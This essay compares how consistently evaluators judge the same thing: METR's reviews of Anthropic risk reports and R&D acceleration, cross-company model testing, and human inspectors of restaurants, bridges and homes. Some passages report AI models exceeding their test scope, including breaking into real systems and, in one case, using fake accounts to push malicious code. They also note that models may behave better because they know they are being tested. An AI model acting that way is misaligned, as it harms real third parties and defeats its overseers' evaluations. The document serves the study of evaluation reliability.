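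METR's review of Anthropic's previous report, from February, shows the effect of the evidence more directly, because the reviewer stays the same. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026) found that a staff survey in the report was weak evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

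METR accepted the company's rating both times but found the argument for it inadequate. This record can't show whether METR would recognise a high risk. If two reviewers call every case "low", they agree 100% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so Cohen's kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

### How much AI was speeding up research

METR disagreed more with Anthropic over the August report's section on automated R&D. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

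In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

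According to Brinsa, METR suggested that a figure of about 2 would have been more informative than a statement that it was below 2. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The two organisations were looking at almost the same number. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarised Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the company's own doubt, which readers needed to know about to judge whether the threshold had been crossed.

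Alongside that review, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration as of October, based on much greater access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

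METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other defensible analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
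| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore could not show whether progress had doubled. METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish.

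### What an outside reader could work out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

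Readers with only public evidence had already reached different views. Anthropic had stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research doubted Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain and asked what question the staff survey had used.

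Some of these disagreements are about different quantities. Higher output per researcher does not speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' output:

doubled output: √2 ≈ 1.4 times the speed

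fourfold output: √4 = 2 times the speed

Progress in overall capabilities also depends on the computing power used for training, so it would speed up by less. Kwa's finding is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that the overall speedup factor was below 2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could have seen one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and no other change of pace. Adding scores from unreleased internal models made that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

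A reader of the public August report could have suspected that Anthropic was near the threshold but would have had to disagree with the company's statement. METR's November assessment made the conclusion easier to reach. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. After reading the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

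Even so, she could not check METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic had redacted the reasons for it. METR put AI's share at perhaps 80% and called this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about the share. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

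METR saw evidence that outside readers did not, so a difference between their conclusions is a poor measure of how strict either is. When only one reviewer can see the decisive evidence, nobody else can repeat the judgment. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

A reviewer also depends on what the developer agrees to provide. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work.

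Developers sometimes overlook some of their own evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Outside reviewers working only from the original set would have missed it too.

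### Has anyone outside judged the same report twice?

There appears to be no published case in which two outside bodies independently judged the same AI company's risk report. The nearest is a pilot from October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through autonomous misbehaviour was very low. Anthropic released the report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an outside review by METR. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

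A second review would also need to cover the same text. METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated R&D twice, once as it first received the report and once anticipating Anthropic's planned changes. A later reviewer would have read a document that METR's criticism had already improved, and would probably have had fewer objections.

Anthropic, which built Claude Mythos 5, and UK AISI, which tested it, have independently analysed the same incident. UK AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published its own report alongside Anthropic's.

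The developer and the outside reviewers both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware that someone was testing them. They could therefore agree on every observed action and still draw different conclusions about safety.

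### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also tested its own models for comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested the same six models, but for different behaviours. OpenAI tested whether models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to bypass their rules, made up facts and schemed. Anthropic concentrated on behaviours such as sycophancy, cooperation with misuse and self-preservation, often in long simulated conversations. When a model looked worse in one company's tests than in the other's, the cause could have been the topic, the test design or the evaluator, which makes it hard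 to measure the evaluator's effect from these results.

Each company also knew its own models better and competed with the company whose models it was testing. Familiarity or self-interest could have raised the scores a company gave its own models. Either would appear as a pattern difference, with each evaluator scoring certain models unusually favourably. To measure it, both companies would have had to run the same brief on all six models. If Anthropic's tests put Claude 10 points ahead of OpenAI's models and OpenAI's tests put Claude only 2 points ahead, the 8-point difference would measure how much Claude's lead depended on who did the testing. A neutral third evaluator would help show which company's results were further from the truth.

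### Many analysts, one dataset

Social scientists and neuroscientists have run the controlled version of this comparison by giving many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered more than 2,000 players in the top leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. Each team chose its own statistical method and saw feedback from other teams before finalizing its analysis.

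Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between players' skin tone and red cards, and nine did not. Their estimates of the odds ratio, which compares dark-skinned players' odds of a red card with light-skinned players' odds, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The lowest estimate implies slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, and the highest implies nearly three times the odds. Much of the difference came from choices such as which other player characteristics to adjust for. The teams' statistical expertise, their earlier beliefs about the answer, and peer ratings of the quality of their analyses did not readily explain the spread.

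In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans, taken while 108 people decided whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams used exactly the same procedure. On average, about 20% of teams disagreed with the majority verdict for each hypothesis.

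The chance that two randomly chosen teams would give opposite verdicts follows from the number on each side:

chance of disagreement = (teams saying yes × teams saying no) / number of possible pairs

| Question | Teams that found an effect | Chance that two teams disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Football: skin tone and red cards | 20 of 29 | 44% |
| Brain imaging: most widely supported hypothesis | 59 of 70 | 27% |
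| Brain imaging: most divisive hypothesis | 26 of 70 | 47% |
| Brain imaging: each of the three least supported hypotheses | 4 of 70 | 11% |

On the most divisive questions, teams disagreed about as often as if they had tossed coins, so knowing one team's verdict was almost no help in predicting another's.

Many of the brain-imaging teams that reached opposite conclusions had produced similar maps of brain activity at an earlier stage. Their choices of software, smoothing and statistical correction affected whether a similar pattern passed the final test. The same can happen with a risk threshold, where estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically identical but lead to opposite verdicts. Such cases would be easy to recognise if reviewers published their estimates alongside their verdicts.

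Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would support each hypothesis. Even traders who had analysed the data themselves expected too many positive findings.

Reviews of AI risk reports could vary more than these analyses, because reviewers have to decide what to ask for and whom to interview, while the football and brain-imaging teams all received the same data. The reviews could also vary less, because each reviewer starts with the developer's own argument, which could lead several of them to the same answer.

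Even within one organisation, METR's estimates of research acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions. After eleven weeks on the same assessment, most of the team accepted a figure of about 2, but some did not. Teams from separate organisations would probably have differed more.

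## Restaurant inspectors: peer calibration and rotation

The football and brain-imaging teams disagreed partly because each could choose its own method. Restaurant inspectors have much less freedom, because everyone in a department applies the same health code, but they also disagree often. Health departments have tried several ways to make inspectors more consistent, and one tested its method in a randomised trial.

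### Pairing inspectors in King County

Public Health – Seattle & King County, the largest health department in Washington State, inspects about 11,000 food businesses. In 2014 it was planning to display ratings at restaurants, and restaurant owners and its own staff worried that a rating would depend on who did the inspection. It worked with Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, to test peer review, in which inspectors assess one another's work. Half of the department's food inspectors, chosen at random, took part in the trial, and the rest carried on as before (Ho 2017, *Does Peer Review Work?*).

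For 16 weeks, each participant spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, described the rules in a presentation (Elias, 2017, *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*). Pairs visited full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns leading the visits. Each inspector filled in a separate form before the two compared results. At weekly meetings, participants discussed the parts of the code that had caused the most disagreement, and the department used these discussions to write guidance and plan training.

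*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that when two inspectors visited the same kitchen together, they cited different major code items in about 60% of inspections. The share of individual items they disagreed about was probably far smaller. Suppose the form has 27 major items, as on the model form that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted in 2004, and that disagreements on different items are independent. Two inspectors who agree on each item 96.7% of the time would then agree on the whole list only 40% of the time (0.967²⁷). Similarly, two AI evaluators who are very likely to agree on any single finding will probably still differ somewhere in a long report.

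The 96.7% figure also makes inspectors look more consistent than they were, because most items are in order in most kitchens and inspectors can easily agree about those. The disagreements were concentrated in the harder cases. Ho recounts that in one restaurant, both inspectors saw Caesar salad dressing made with raw eggs but disagreed about whether to cite a violation. The department's own account, *Two heads are better than one* in Public Health Insider, says that inspectors generally agreed about the risks in a kitchen but recorded them differently. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) found that inspectors cited critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, much more reliably than non-critical ones.

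The 60% figure probably understates how much two inspectors would differ if they worked alone. During a joint visit, the lead inspector decided which fridges to open and which questions to ask, and the second inspector saw the results. The pairs therefore differed mainly in how they judged the same evidence. Inspectors on separate visits would also differ in what they looked for.

### Training inspectors to use their discretion

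Inspectors disagreed partly because they were unsure how much discretion the code allowed. One rule lets a kitchen keep food without refrigeration or heating for up to four hours if it meets five conditions. Elias's training exercise sets out how much discretion an inspector has on each condition.

| Condition | Inspector's discretion |
|---|---|
| The food is a working supply or ready to eat immediately | None |
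| The kitchen has written procedures | Some, over how detailed they must be |
| The food starts at a safe temperature (41°F if cold, 135°F if hot) | None over the rule, some over how to check it |
| Staff mark the food | None over the rule, some over the type of marking |
| Staff serve or discard the food within four hours | None |

Inspectors then applied the conditions to short scenarios. In one, a school salad bar had written procedures and threw away its leftovers after an hour, but its canned beans had started at room temperature. That is a violation, and the inspector has no discretion. In another, a kitchen marked its cooked meat correctly but couldn't find its written procedures. Because this was the first time inspectors had found the kitchen using the rule, the inspector "could" pass it, according to the answer sheet, and ask for the procedures by the next visit.

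An inspector who failed the second kitchen would presumably also have been following the guidance. The exercise gets inspectors to agree on which decisions are fixed and lets them differ on the rest.

### More citations, and probably less spread

Ho measured the effect of peer review using more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to cite 17% to 19% more violations. This range is too narrow to be a confidence interval for a trial with so few inspectors, and more likely reflects different ways of calculating the effect.

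Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, which brought them closer to their stricter colleagues. The evidence that differences between inspectors shrank is weaker than the evidence for the increase, and Ho writes only that peer review "appeared" to reduce variability. One reason is that how precisely the spread between inspectors can be estimated depends heavily on the number of inspectors, however many restaurants each one visits. If each group had 20 inspectors, the standard deviation in each would have a standard error of about 16%, and the ratio of the two standard deviations would have one of about 23%. A real reduction of a quarter would then be hard to tell from chance.

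Citations can also rise without inspectors detecting more violations. Some inspectors probably did find more. Ray Solis, an experienced inspector, habitually asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers, which can look spotless while the inside is filthy. Three colleagues mentioned learning from him, and anyone who copied the habit would have found problems they used to miss. But other inspectors may only have started writing up problems they used to handle by talking to the manager. That would make the records more consistent without improving anyone's ability to spot a hazard. The trial had no independent list of the violations in each kitchen, so it can't show how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from more reporting.

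The trial tested peer review as a package of joint visits, weekly discussions and new guidance, so a department that copied only the joint visits might get a smaller effect.

### Whether the gains lasted, and what they cost

The department made peer review permanent, with joint inspections every month or two, and extended it to the control group, which ended the comparison. Elias's charts follow the two groups' solo inspections for 25 weeks, so they provide little evidence about the effect after several years of less frequent pairing.

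After the county introduced restaurant ratings in January 2017, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. To check whether kitchens had become safer, the county had independent contractors observe the same kinds of risk without reporting to restaurant owners. Eighteen months into the rollout, Ho and Elias had found no appreciable change in these risks. The inspectors had therefore probably become more lenient once their findings affected a public rating, even though peer review continued.

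According to Elias, the permanent programme raised the time each inspector spends on meetings, training and quality checks from 145 hours a year to 189, or from 7% of the working year to 9%. Most of the extra time goes on joint inspections, which take up 96 hours a year.

Elias does not give the number of inspections forgone, but we can estimate it by assuming that a pair completes as many inspections in a day as one person would. Each inspector then loses half a day's inspections for every day spent in a pair. At 96 hours a year, that is 48 hours' worth, or about 2.3% of the year's work. Peer review would have to raise citations per visit by only about 2.4% to make up for the lost visits, far less than the 17% to 19% increase in the trial. During the trial, when inspectors paired up every week, the same calculation gives a loss of about 10% before counting the weekly meetings.

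Substantial differences between inspectors remained, so the county also designed its ratings to depend less on who had visited. A restaurant's rating uses its average critical violations over its last four routine inspections. Averaging four visits halves the random error, but it doesn't correct for an inspector's strictness if the same person made all four. The county therefore ranks each restaurant against others in its ZIP code. The department mostly assigns inspectors by ZIP code, so a strict inspector raises the violation count of every restaurant there and leaves their ranking about the same.

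If restaurants in one area really are dirtier than those in another, the ZIP code adjustment hides the difference, because it ranks restaurants within areas. Ho and Elias say that elected officials found the adjustment contentious and that it may be hard to explain to the public.

### Checklists made no measurable difference

A checklist is a much cheaper remedy than peer review, and the surgeon Atul Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) popularized it. King County had already tested it unintentionally. Its inspectors recorded all violations from memory until 2005, when a new health code put critical violations on a checklist. They still recorded non-critical violations from memory.

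Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018), in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, used this change as a natural experiment. They looked at 15 violations whose content had stayed the same, in 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors who had served both before and after the change. Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the items left off the checklist to estimate what would have happened without it:

checklist effect = change in citations of checklist items − change in citations of other items

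If inspectors cited both kinds of item 10% more often after 2005, for example, something other than the checklist must have caused the rise. The researchers also compared the same inspectors at the same restaurants, so changes in staff or in the mix of businesses could not explain the result.

The checklist had no detectable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate one. But inspectors' behaviour changed markedly when the new code raised a violation from non-critical to critical without changing its content. They seem to have already known what was on the list and responded to how much a finding would count.

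The study's estimate is an average across inspectors, so the checklist could have improved consistency without affecting that estimate, by making lenient inspectors stricter and strict ones more lenient.

A Florida study points the other way. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Lee and Jin found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible ones. The two results may be compatible, because an experienced inspector can probably remember the couple of dozen most serious violations, but nobody can remember 1,000. The new device could also have changed how inspectors worked in other ways, whereas the King County study isolated the effect of the list.

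Much of the enthusiasm for checklists comes from surgery, where hospitals usually introduced them alongside other changes. In the best-known study, of eight hospitals, the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%, but the study had no control group, and the hospitals had also received data on their own failures and held presentations for staff. Ho and colleagues reviewed randomised trials in medicine, whose main findings were significantly positive in 11 cases, inconclusive in nine and negative in one.

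A standard reporting template would make AI evaluations easier to read and compare. Going by the King County result, it would do less to make evaluators' judgments more consistent, unless it reminded them of checks they would otherwise forget.

### Fresh eyes and different standards

Rotation changes who inspects a business instead of how they inspect it. When a new inspector takes over a restaurant and finds more violations, there are at least two possible reasons: the newcomer may be stricter in general, or may notice things that the previous inspector had stopped seeing. If the kitchen itself hasn't changed,

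change in violations found = difference in strictness + effect of fresh eyes

Researchers can separate the two by using each inspector's record at other restaurants. In an invented example, inspector A finds an average of 8 violations on repeat visits to similar restaurants, and inspector B finds 10.

| | B takes over from A | A takes over from B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the previous inspector | 8 | 10 |
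| Expected from the new inspector's usual strictness | 10 | 8 |
| Found by the new inspector | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Raw change | +44% | −8% |
| Effect of fresh eyes | +15% | +15% |

The raw changes point in opposite directions, although fresh eyes add 15% in both cases.

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, made this kind of adjustment for differences in standards among restaurant inspectors in Florida. They found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. This is about as large as the effect of peer review in King County.

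Jin and Lee think the likely cause is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. Restaurants may also adapt to a familiar inspector. A manager who knows that one inspector always checks the fridges will keep them in order, and a newcomer who starts with the dishwasher will find more violations. Rotation helps in both cases, but a reminder to concentrate would help only in the first.

If the extra attention lasts for just one visit, the average gain from rotation is easy to estimate:

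average gain = gain on a first visit / number of visits before the next change

With a first-visit gain of 15%, changing inspectors at every visit would raise the average by 15%, every second visit by 7.5%, and every fifth visit by 3%. An agency that rotates its staff only every few years would therefore get little of the benefit.

The main objection to rotation is that newcomers lack local knowledge. Jin and Lee's estimate already accounts for any violations newcomers missed as a result, because it compares what they found with what the experienced inspector had found, and newcomers still found more. Remembering a restaurant's past violations may also give an inspector only a small advantage, since Ashwood and colleagues found little evidence that repeat violations signalled a higher risk.

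Rotation has drawbacks that a count of violations doesn't measure. Inspectors new to an area need time to learn it, and they meet more resistance. Elias told Stanford Lawyer that inspectors on a first visit often hear "the last inspector didn't do it like that", which can make them doubt one another. An inspector who knows a business may also be better at getting its staff to change their habits.

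### The previous kitchen and the time of day

The same inspector may also judge the same kitchen differently depending on when the visit takes place. Ibanez and Toffel studied such differences in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Their sample covered 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety Inspection Scheduling Can Positively Impact Foodborne Illness Rates* (2018).

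Inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they had visited was in poor condition or had got worse since its last inspection. The more likely reason is that a bad experience makes inspectors more suspicious at their next stop. Neighbouring restaurants might also share the same problems, which could explain two bad results in a row but would less easily explain the effect of a recent decline at the first restaurant.

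The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors also cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day. At that rate, an inspector would cite about 12% fewer violations at the fifth inspection than at the first (1 − 0.968⁴). Citations also fell by 5.1% when a visit was likely to make the inspector finish late.

Unlike most occasion error, these effects are predictable, so managers can plan for them. An agency could send its inspectors to the riskiest restaurants first, or avoid starting inspections late in the day. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors could cite 11% more violations if managers accounted for these effects when scheduling.

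The health benefits are much less certain. Food Safety Magazine reports that better scheduling could prevent 51,000 hospitalisations a year. But foodborne illness hospitalises only about 128,000 Americans a year, so an 11% rise in citations would have to prevent 40% of these hospitalisations. According to Ho and Elias, the evidence is mixed on whether inspection scores are related to outbreaks at all.

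### What AI evaluators could copy

AI evaluators could adopt King County's method most easily for grading. The county's inspectors disagreed mainly about how to classify things they had both seen, as the human graders and judge models sometimes did in the government institutes' agent exercise. Evaluators could grade a shared set of transcripts separately, discuss the ones they disagreed on, and write down which decisions are fixed and which are up to the grader. This would be cheaper than pairing inspectors because nobody has to travel, and any number of people can grade the same transcript without seeing one another's verdicts.

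Peer calibration would do much less to reduce differences in how evaluators test. King County's inspectors all used one code, and on joint visits they followed the same route around the same kitchen. AI evaluators design their own tests, so two teams that grade transcripts identically could still produce very different transcripts. To calibrate test design, both teams would have to build their own tests of the same model and compare them, which takes weeks instead of a day.

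Other experiments with peer review also suggest caution. In *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, Ho and Ouellette (2020) recruited 336 scientists to comment on US patent applications. The results were weaker and the cost higher than they had expected. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* reviews randomised experiments on the peer review of research, where reviewers judge something new each time, as AI evaluators often do. Changes to the review process often altered reviewers' behaviour, but there was less evidence that they improved reviewers' judgment. The verdict also depended on who reviewed the work and what they already knew about its subject.

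AI evaluators would also struggle to tell whether calibration had worked. If the number of problems found typically varies between evaluations by half its average, a trial would need about 120 evaluations in each group to have a good chance of detecting an 18% improvement. A health department does that many inspections in days, but all the third-party AI evaluators together might need years to do that many evaluations. A trial of grading alone is more realistic, because a single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts to grade.

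Calibration could harm red teaming, because teams that work differently find more weaknesses between them. In King County, the lenient inspectors moved towards the strict ones, but discussion could equally persuade a strict minority to relax. Red teams could avoid some of the harm by calibrating how they judge a successful attack while still developing their attacks separately.

Rotation is harder to copy in AI evaluation. A health department can swap two inspectors and change little else, but a new AI evaluator usually brings new tests as well, so a different result could arise because the newcomer notices something its predecessor missed, applies stricter standards or uses different tasks. Rotation also loses more local knowledge. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single assessment, and a new evaluator would have to learn much of the same background. On the other hand, developers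 can adapt to a familiar evaluator more than restaurants can, because they can train a model on the kinds of test it has faced before.

When a new evaluator takes over, a frozen copy of the last model its predecessor tested would make it easier to separate differences between evaluators from differences between models. The new evaluator could begin by testing that copy. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much the evaluators differ, and any further change on the next model would be more likely to come from the model itself.

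The scheduling results apply wherever people grade by hand. Unlike software, people get tired, and someone who has just read 50 alarming transcripts from one model may also judge the next model more harshly. Evaluators can prevent this carryover with very little extra work by mixing the models' transcripts in random order and hiding which model wrote each one.

The fall in citations after King County introduced ratings may be the most worrying result for AI evaluation. AI evaluators often rely on the developer's goodwill, so they have at least as much reason as restaurant inspectors to become more lenient. The county could detect the change only because it had contractors whose observations had no consequences for the restaurants, and AI evaluators would need a similar outside check.

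## Building and bridge inspectors rating the same structure

Many inspectors can rate the same bridge separately because, unlike a kitchen, which can change between visits, a bridge hardly changes in a few months. For *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) brought in 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies for ten inspection tasks on seven bridges. The inspectors all had the same instructions and tools, and they generally said the inspections were much like their normal work.

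### Ratings of the same bridge

Six of the tasks were routine inspections. US inspectors rate a bridge's deck, its superstructure (the beams or trusses that hold up the deck) and its substructure (the piers and abutments) from 0 to 9. Each rating has a short definition. For example, a 6 means minor deterioration, while a 5 means the main parts are sound but may have slight cracking or loss of material. FHWA specialists set a reference rating for each element.

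On average, inspectors gave the same element between four and five different ratings. This is how 48 of them rated one deck that the specialists had rated 4:

| Rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inspectors | 1 | 0 | 16 | 20 | 9 | 2 |

Two of these inspectors picked at random would have given the same rating 31% of the time and ratings at least two points apart 23% of the time.

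Across all 18 elements, 42% of ratings matched the specialists' reference rating and 89% were within one point of it. The specialists could have been wrong, so FHWA also calculated the highest share of ratings that could have been correct. That share was 52%, reached if the most common rating for each element was the correct one. If two neighbouring ratings could both be reasonable for the same element, the maximum rises to 81%. Vague definitions could therefore explain much, but not all, of the disagreement.

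The study's best-known figure is a prediction that only 68% of ratings by all US inspectors would fall within one point of the average. In the ratings FHWA collected, about 81% did.

Some of the spread arose because some inspectors gave higher ratings overall than others. Those who rated one part of a bridge above the reference tended to rate the other parts above it too. If the specialists' reference ratings were right, inspectors also shared a bias toward the middle of the scale, rating good elements too low and poor elements too high. All six elements with a reference rating of 4 averaged above 4, and one averaged 5.2.

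Inspectors from the same state didn't always agree on the aim of the work either. FHWA asked them whether their agency mainly wanted to comply with the national standard or to find every defect. In ten states, the two inspectors gave opposite answers.

### Defects that most inspectors missed

Two other tasks were in-depth inspections, in which inspectors examine parts of a bridge up close for problems a routine visit would miss. FHWA had listed the defects in advance and planted two of them.

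| Defect | Found on first bridge (%) | Found on second bridge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing paint | 100 | 66 |
| General corrosion | 98 | 55 |
| Misaligned bearing | 50 | – |
| Corroded rivet heads | 45 | – |
| Three bolt defects | – | 19 to 32 each |
| Impact damage | 17 | – |
| Distorted member | – | 11 |
| Planted weld crack | 7 | – |
| Planted missing rivet head | 5 | – |
| Seven signs of weld cracks | – | 2 to 7 each |

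On the second bridge, the inspectors had just over 300 chances between them to spot a sign of a crack in a weld. They succeeded 12 times, or 3.9%, and seven inspectors accounted for all 12. At that rate, two inspectors would both miss a given crack 92% of the time. It would take about 58 inspectors to have a 90% chance that at least one found it.

Inspectors also seemed to notice different kinds of defect. Of the five who spotted the distorted member on the second bridge, three had also spotted the impact damage on the first, compared with 17% of all inspectors. None of the five found a weld crack. The groups are tiny, so this evidence is only suggestive.

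In another task, 22 teams surveyed a concrete deck for delamination, where layers of concrete have separated under the surface. Most dragged a chain across the deck and listened for a hollow sound. FHWA put the damaged share at about 19%, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that. The results differed partly because some teams drew a rectangle around each damaged patch, while others traced its outline and so reported a smaller area. The teams also had to work without marking the deck, which made it harder to record positions accurately.

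Combining the teams' maps worked better. The areas that at least one team marked as damaged covered 69% of the deck, but the areas that five or more teams marked covered 21% and matched FHWA's own map fairly well. An agency without such a map for comparison, though, wouldn't have known to require agreement from five teams instead of three or ten.

### Which inspectors did better

FHWA tested the inspectors' eyesight, gave them questionnaires and recorded the conditions they worked in. Routine ratings were related to an inspector's fear of traffic, near vision, colour vision and formal training in bridge inspection. They were also related to the light, the wind and how rushed the inspector felt. An engineering licence, general education and years of experience made little difference.

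Whether inspectors found weld cracks seems to have depended most on how they inspected the welds. Those who found a crack stood closer to the welds, looked from more angles and were more likely to use a flashlight. They were also more comfortable with heights, which mattered because they worked from a lift more than 15 metres up. About 40% of inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look.

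Inspectors who found cracks inspected fewer bridges a year than average. FHWA suggests that inspectors who cover many bridges may rush or have less practice at in-depth inspections.

These relationships are only suggestive, because with so many possible factors and only 49 people, some would appear by chance. Inspectors who found defects also took longer, but the defects may have caused the extra time, since each one has to be examined and written up. The inspectors' ratings of their own past performance did little to distinguish them, since none of the 48 who answered rated themselves below average.

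### Energy ratings of the same homes

Bridge inspectors use judgment to turn what they see into a rating, whereas home energy assessors in the UK record a home's features and software calculates the rating. The home's Energy Performance Certificate (EPC) shows the result as a score, normally from 1 to 100, and a band from A (best) to G.

The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Green Deal Assessment Mystery Shopping Research* (2014) had 48 householders pose as ordinary customers and book four assessments each. The researchers could compare the results for 29 homes, where they also arranged a fifth assessment as a reference. Almost two thirds of the homes got ratings in at least two bands, and two homes got ratings in three. A home's highest and lowest scores were 11 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. UK guidance says that 95% of ratings should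 be within 5 points of the truth, which would need a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

Jenkins, Simpson and Peacock (2017), in *Investigating the consistency and quality of EPC ratings and assessments*, analysed the same 29 homes to find which inputs differed. Assessors disagreed most about roofs. All four gave the roof the same efficiency rating in only six homes, partly because some didn't go into the loft and entered a poor default rating instead. Measurements of floor area differed by an average of 14%, but this was probably not the main cause of the differences in scores, because in one home the assessors almost agreed on floor area and still produced scores 19 points apart. Older homes seemed to get less consistent ratings, perhaps because their walls are harder to classify and more of them have been altered.

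In three homes, the reference assessor's estimate of heating costs was closer to an outlier than to the other assessments, so the majority was not always the best guide.

No assessor visited more than one of the homes, so the study can't show whether some assessors are stricter in general or only disagreed about particular houses.

Each customer also received advice based on how the household used energy, and this advice varied even more. The four assessors never all agreed on how many hours a day a home was heated, although the researchers had told householders to give each assessor the same information. For one home, the answers were 6, 5, 3 and 1.5 hours. In two homes, the number of recommended improvements ranged from one to seven. Assessors chose what to recommend in two ways, both defensible. The Department of Energy and Climate Change found that some listed every possible measure,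 while others listed only those that suited the occupant.

Jenkins and colleagues describe an Italian study in which 162 trainees assessed the same detached house. Of these, 72% gave it a D, 14% a C and 9% an E, while six trainees gave it a B and one an A. Two trainees picked at random would have disagreed about 45% of the time.

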